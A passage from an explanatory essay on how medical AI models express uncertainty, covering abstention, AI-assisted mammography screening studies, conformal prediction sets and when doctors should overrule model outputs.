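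The test's own harm narrows the range further. Vickers and colleagues measure this harm by asking how many people a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer for the scan is 20, each scan's harm equals a twentieth of the benefit of finding a case. At a 50% threshold, scanning the 200 high-risk patients does harm equivalent to 10 cases and gains 40. Scanning all 1,000 would do harm equivalent to 50 cases and gain the same 40, so it would do more harm than good. At a 20% threshold, scanning anyone would be a waste.

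Removing uncertainty is therefore worthwhile when the result could move enough patients across their treatment thresholds to outweigh the harm and expense of finding out. By this standard, some irreducible uncertainty hardly matters, because resolving it would not change anyone's treatment. But net benefit leaves out the value of information that has no effect on treatment, such as a more precise prognosis that a woman may want for planning the last year of her life.

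### Models that decline to answer

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical models should be able to abstain, much as an unsure doctor consults a colleague. One method assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and α, between 0 and 1, to abstaining. If the more likely answer has probability q, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so abstaining is better whenever 1 − q is greater than α.

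With α at 0.2, a model in the 1,000-patient example would answer "no" for the 800 patients at 10% and abstain for the 200 at 60%. Its answers would be correct for 90% of those 800 patients, compared with 84% of all 1,000 if it never abstained. The total penalty for errors and abstentions would fall from 160 to 120.

Abstaining does not remove uncertainty by itself, because someone still has to decide about the 200. A doctor who sees only the same records can expect to be wrong about at least 80 of them, like the model. Passing the 200 to a doctor helps if the doctor knows something the records leave out or can order the scan. A model may also abstain when too few past patients resemble the new one. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, withholding any prediction that rests on the equivalent of fewer than ten patients, which might mean no prediction for the marathon runner with heart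 failure.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that tested abstention on 41,469 past mammography examinations. Verboom and colleagues used a model that produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. They chose cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. If the model was certain, they accepted its verdict, and otherwise two radiologists read the images as usual.

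The model was certain about 38% of the examinations. The scheme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The AUROC was 0.96 where the model was certain and 0.87 where it wasn't. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain one (8.6), so the model was not certain only about healthy women. Younger women with dense breasts had uncertain results more often, so they would benefit less from the scheme.

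Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, point out a weakness of testing software on old examinations. If only the software finds an image suspicious, nobody knows whether the woman had cancer, because she was not examined further at the time. Their study followed 461,818 women through the German screening programme. The software labelled 56.7% of the examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and did not classify the rest. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, an alert prompted a second look.

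Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so these rates depend on a statistical adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the adjusted gain came from in situ cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. The evidence that the "normal" label was reliable is stronger. Radiologists found cancer in only 20 of the 154,891 examinations with that label in the software group, though they may have missed others.

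### Lists that usually contain the truth

A model that can't settle on one diagnosis can still narrow the possibilities. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one in a stated share of cases, such as 90%. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that gives probabilities. Hullman and colleagues describe the steps, which a hospital could apply to breathless patients like this:

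1. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom nobody used to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A score near 1 means that the model had almost ruled out the truth.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

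If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list.

The list grows in hard cases because the model spreads its probability over more diagnoses. A man with a 92% probability of heart failure gets a list of one. The 79-year-old woman might have probabilities of 45% for heart failure, 30% for COPD, 20% for pneumonia and 5% for anything else, and she would get a list of three. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* uses such lists for inherited eye diseases, and they are short for easy images and longer for ambiguous ones. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but the lists are longer.

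The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. In the 1,000-patient example, with "ill" and "healthy" as the possible answers, the same steps give a cut-off score of 0.6, so the list includes any answer with a probability of at least 40%. The 800 low-risk patients get the list "healthy", and the 200 high-risk patients get both answers. The lists contain the truth for 920 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the guarantee. But 80 of the 200 ill patients get a list that contains only "healthy", so the lists contain the truth for only 60% of ill patients.

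Real tests show milder versions of this. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, the standard method made 490 errors on 4,900 pneumonia images, which is exactly the promised 90% coverage. But coverage was 92.0% in one class and 84.2% in the other. Kompa and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions. Researchers can guarantee it for chosen groups, such as women over 70, if they have enough data on each group. Hullman and colleagues criticize some papers for calling these sets "personalized".

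The guarantee is also an average over many possible groups of past patients, but a hospital normally does steps 1 to 3 only once, with one group. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the effect of a small group using microscope images of nine types of colon tissue. They aimed for lists that contained the true type 90% of the time. When they set the cut-off with ten images, 19% of the predictors produced lists that contained it less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. A hospital with only a few dozen confirmed cases of a rare disease should not assume that its lists will be right 90% of the time.

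A list that includes the true answer can still be useless. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* tested several methods for grading the narrowing of the spinal canal. The target was to include the true grade 95% of the time, and one method included it every time because it listed all four grades for every patient. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, several experts had labelled each image of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added classes the experts thought unlikely.

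Calibrated probabilities are usually more helpful for a decision than a list of possible diagnoses, because a list doesn't show which of its items is more likely or how unlikely the missing ones are. If the treatment is so safe that doctors should give it whenever the chance of disease is above 5%, they should treat the 800 patients with a 10% chance, even though the list for those patients contains only "healthy". According to Hullman and colleagues, lists suit someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible. Lists can also stop a hurried doctor from considering only the diagnoses that come to mind.

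An ambiguous list is also useful, because it shows that the tests done so far don't settle whether the patient will respond. The uncertainty is irreducible only given those tests, so an ambiguous list is a reason to watch the patient more closely or do further tests. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, advises doctors not to take such a list as a sign that the patient will fail to respond.

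### How a model can hide uncertainty

Software can discard information that a model has already produced, most simply by showing only a risk category. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* (Tan and Assel, 2020) criticises a score that sorts patients into low, intermediate and high risk after surgery for a type of kidney cancer. The cancer returns within five years in 15.4% of the intermediate group, but the risk within that group ranges from about 10% to 25%, depending on the patient's points. Tan and Assel suggest that one patient might want further treatment at a risk of 5% and another only above 35%. A patient who wants treatment only above a risk of 20%, and whose true risk is 25%, would decline it if told "intermediate, about 15%" but accept it if told 25%.

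"This is most likely heart failure" could mean a probability of 45% or 95%, and a language model can write it just as fluently in either case. Kladny and colleagues mention a man who developed bromism, a form of bromide poisoning, after asking a language model for advice on his diet, though one case can't show how common such harm is. Asking the model to add a percentage helps only if someone has checked its calibration. Neural networks scale their outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but Hullman and colleagues note that this step doesn't ensure that the outputs match how often the answers are right.

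Even a calibrated probability may not show how much it would change if the model were trained on different patients. Kompa and colleagues trained a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of the same data. Two patients had similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across these versions was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. Resampling misses most of the spread that the ovarian cancer study found.

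It is less obvious that the spread should affect what a doctor does today. Vickers and colleagues give the example of someone rushing home who can choose between two bus routes, with recorded averages of 30 and 35 minutes. The route with the faster average is the better bet even if the difference is not statistically significant. Likewise, if a doctor must act now and the treatment threshold is 50%, treating is the better bet for both heart patients. The spread matters when the doctor can wait, because a wide one suggests that more data or another test could easily move the patient across the threshold, while a narrow one suggests that waiting would achieve little.

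### What people do with the uncertainty they see

Doctors say they want to know how certain a model is. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Their trust in a model and their continued use of it often depended on whether it agreed with their own judgement. Comparing a new tool with their own judgement is a sensible check, but it could also lead doctors to discard a model in the cases where it would have corrected them.

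The radiologists in the German study saw 2,233 alerts about examinations they had judged clear. They accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. It is harder to know whether those rejections were right, because women who are sent home have no biopsy and a missed cancer may take years to appear. Reading times also varied with the software's verdict. The median was 16 seconds for an examination labelled normal, 30 seconds for one without a verdict and 99 seconds for one that set off an alert.

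British readers in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* were more sceptical. After checking the women's earlier mammograms, which the software didn't use, they dismissed more than half of the 1,345 extra examinations it had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, about the same proportion as in routine screening.

Patients may not accept a screening scheme even if its results are good. Under the Dutch scheme, software alone would make about 19% of the decisions to recall a woman. Verboom told RSNA that women in screening programmes have positive attitudes towards AI, but that most want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggested that radiologists could also review the cases that the software flags for recall.

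None of these studies compared the same decisions with and without the uncertainty on display, so they show that doctors respond to signals of confidence but not whether seeing the uncertainty improves care. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that even researchers misread 95% confidence intervals, and a busy doctor could easily take a 90% prediction set to mean a 90% chance that the set contains the right answer for the patient in the room.

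### Whether benefit to a group is reason enough

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit across a population justifies using it, even though equally good models can disagree about the same patient. They add that models should "inform, not dictate" care, and that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with patients.

Some philosophers object that a doctor treats one person and needs a reason to rely on the model for that person. Suppose the output for a man with a cough is 80% pneumonia, 12% lung cancer and 8% tuberculosis. A doctor could treat "most likely pneumonia" as "pneumonia" and prescribe antibiotics, but it matters to the man whether he actually has pneumonia. On this view, the 80% is a good reason to treat him only if the doctor has grounds to think it is reliable in his case. Such grounds are hard to find when nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its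 output, or when the quality of its training data is in doubt.

Decision thresholds address part of this objection. Treating the most likely diagnosis as certain misuses the probability, because an 8% chance of tuberculosis may be well above the threshold for a sputum test. Doctors can also have good grounds for relying on something they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects.

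But the comparison with aspirin only works if someone has shown that the model helps, and a high AUROC doesn't show that. Barreñada and colleagues also measured relative utility, which is 1 for a perfect model and zero or less for a model that is no better than treating everyone or no one. Across the 59,400 models trained on samples of 10,000 patients, the median was only 0.18 and the lowest was −1.5, even though the average AUROC was high. The argument from group benefit therefore justifies using a model only in the kind of hospital where someone has measured its net benefit or, better, run a trial of its use.

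Even with that evidence, a hospital's doctors still have to decide when to overrule the model. In the 1,000-patient example with a 20% threshold, suppose they overrule it for one patient in ten on hunches unrelated to who is ill. They would treat 116 ill patients and 144 healthy ones, and the net benefit would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. If instead their reasons for overruling it were as informative as the scan, they would double the net benefit at a 50% threshold, from 0.04 to 0.08.

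So the philosophers are right that the doctor should look for reasons specific to the patient, but a feeling of doubt is not one. Earlier mammograms that the software never used are a good reason to override it, and so is a heart patient's marathon running if the model has no data on runners. A hospital can find out whether its doctors' overrides are more like hunches or more like the use of earlier scans by recording each override, the reason for it and what happened to the patient.
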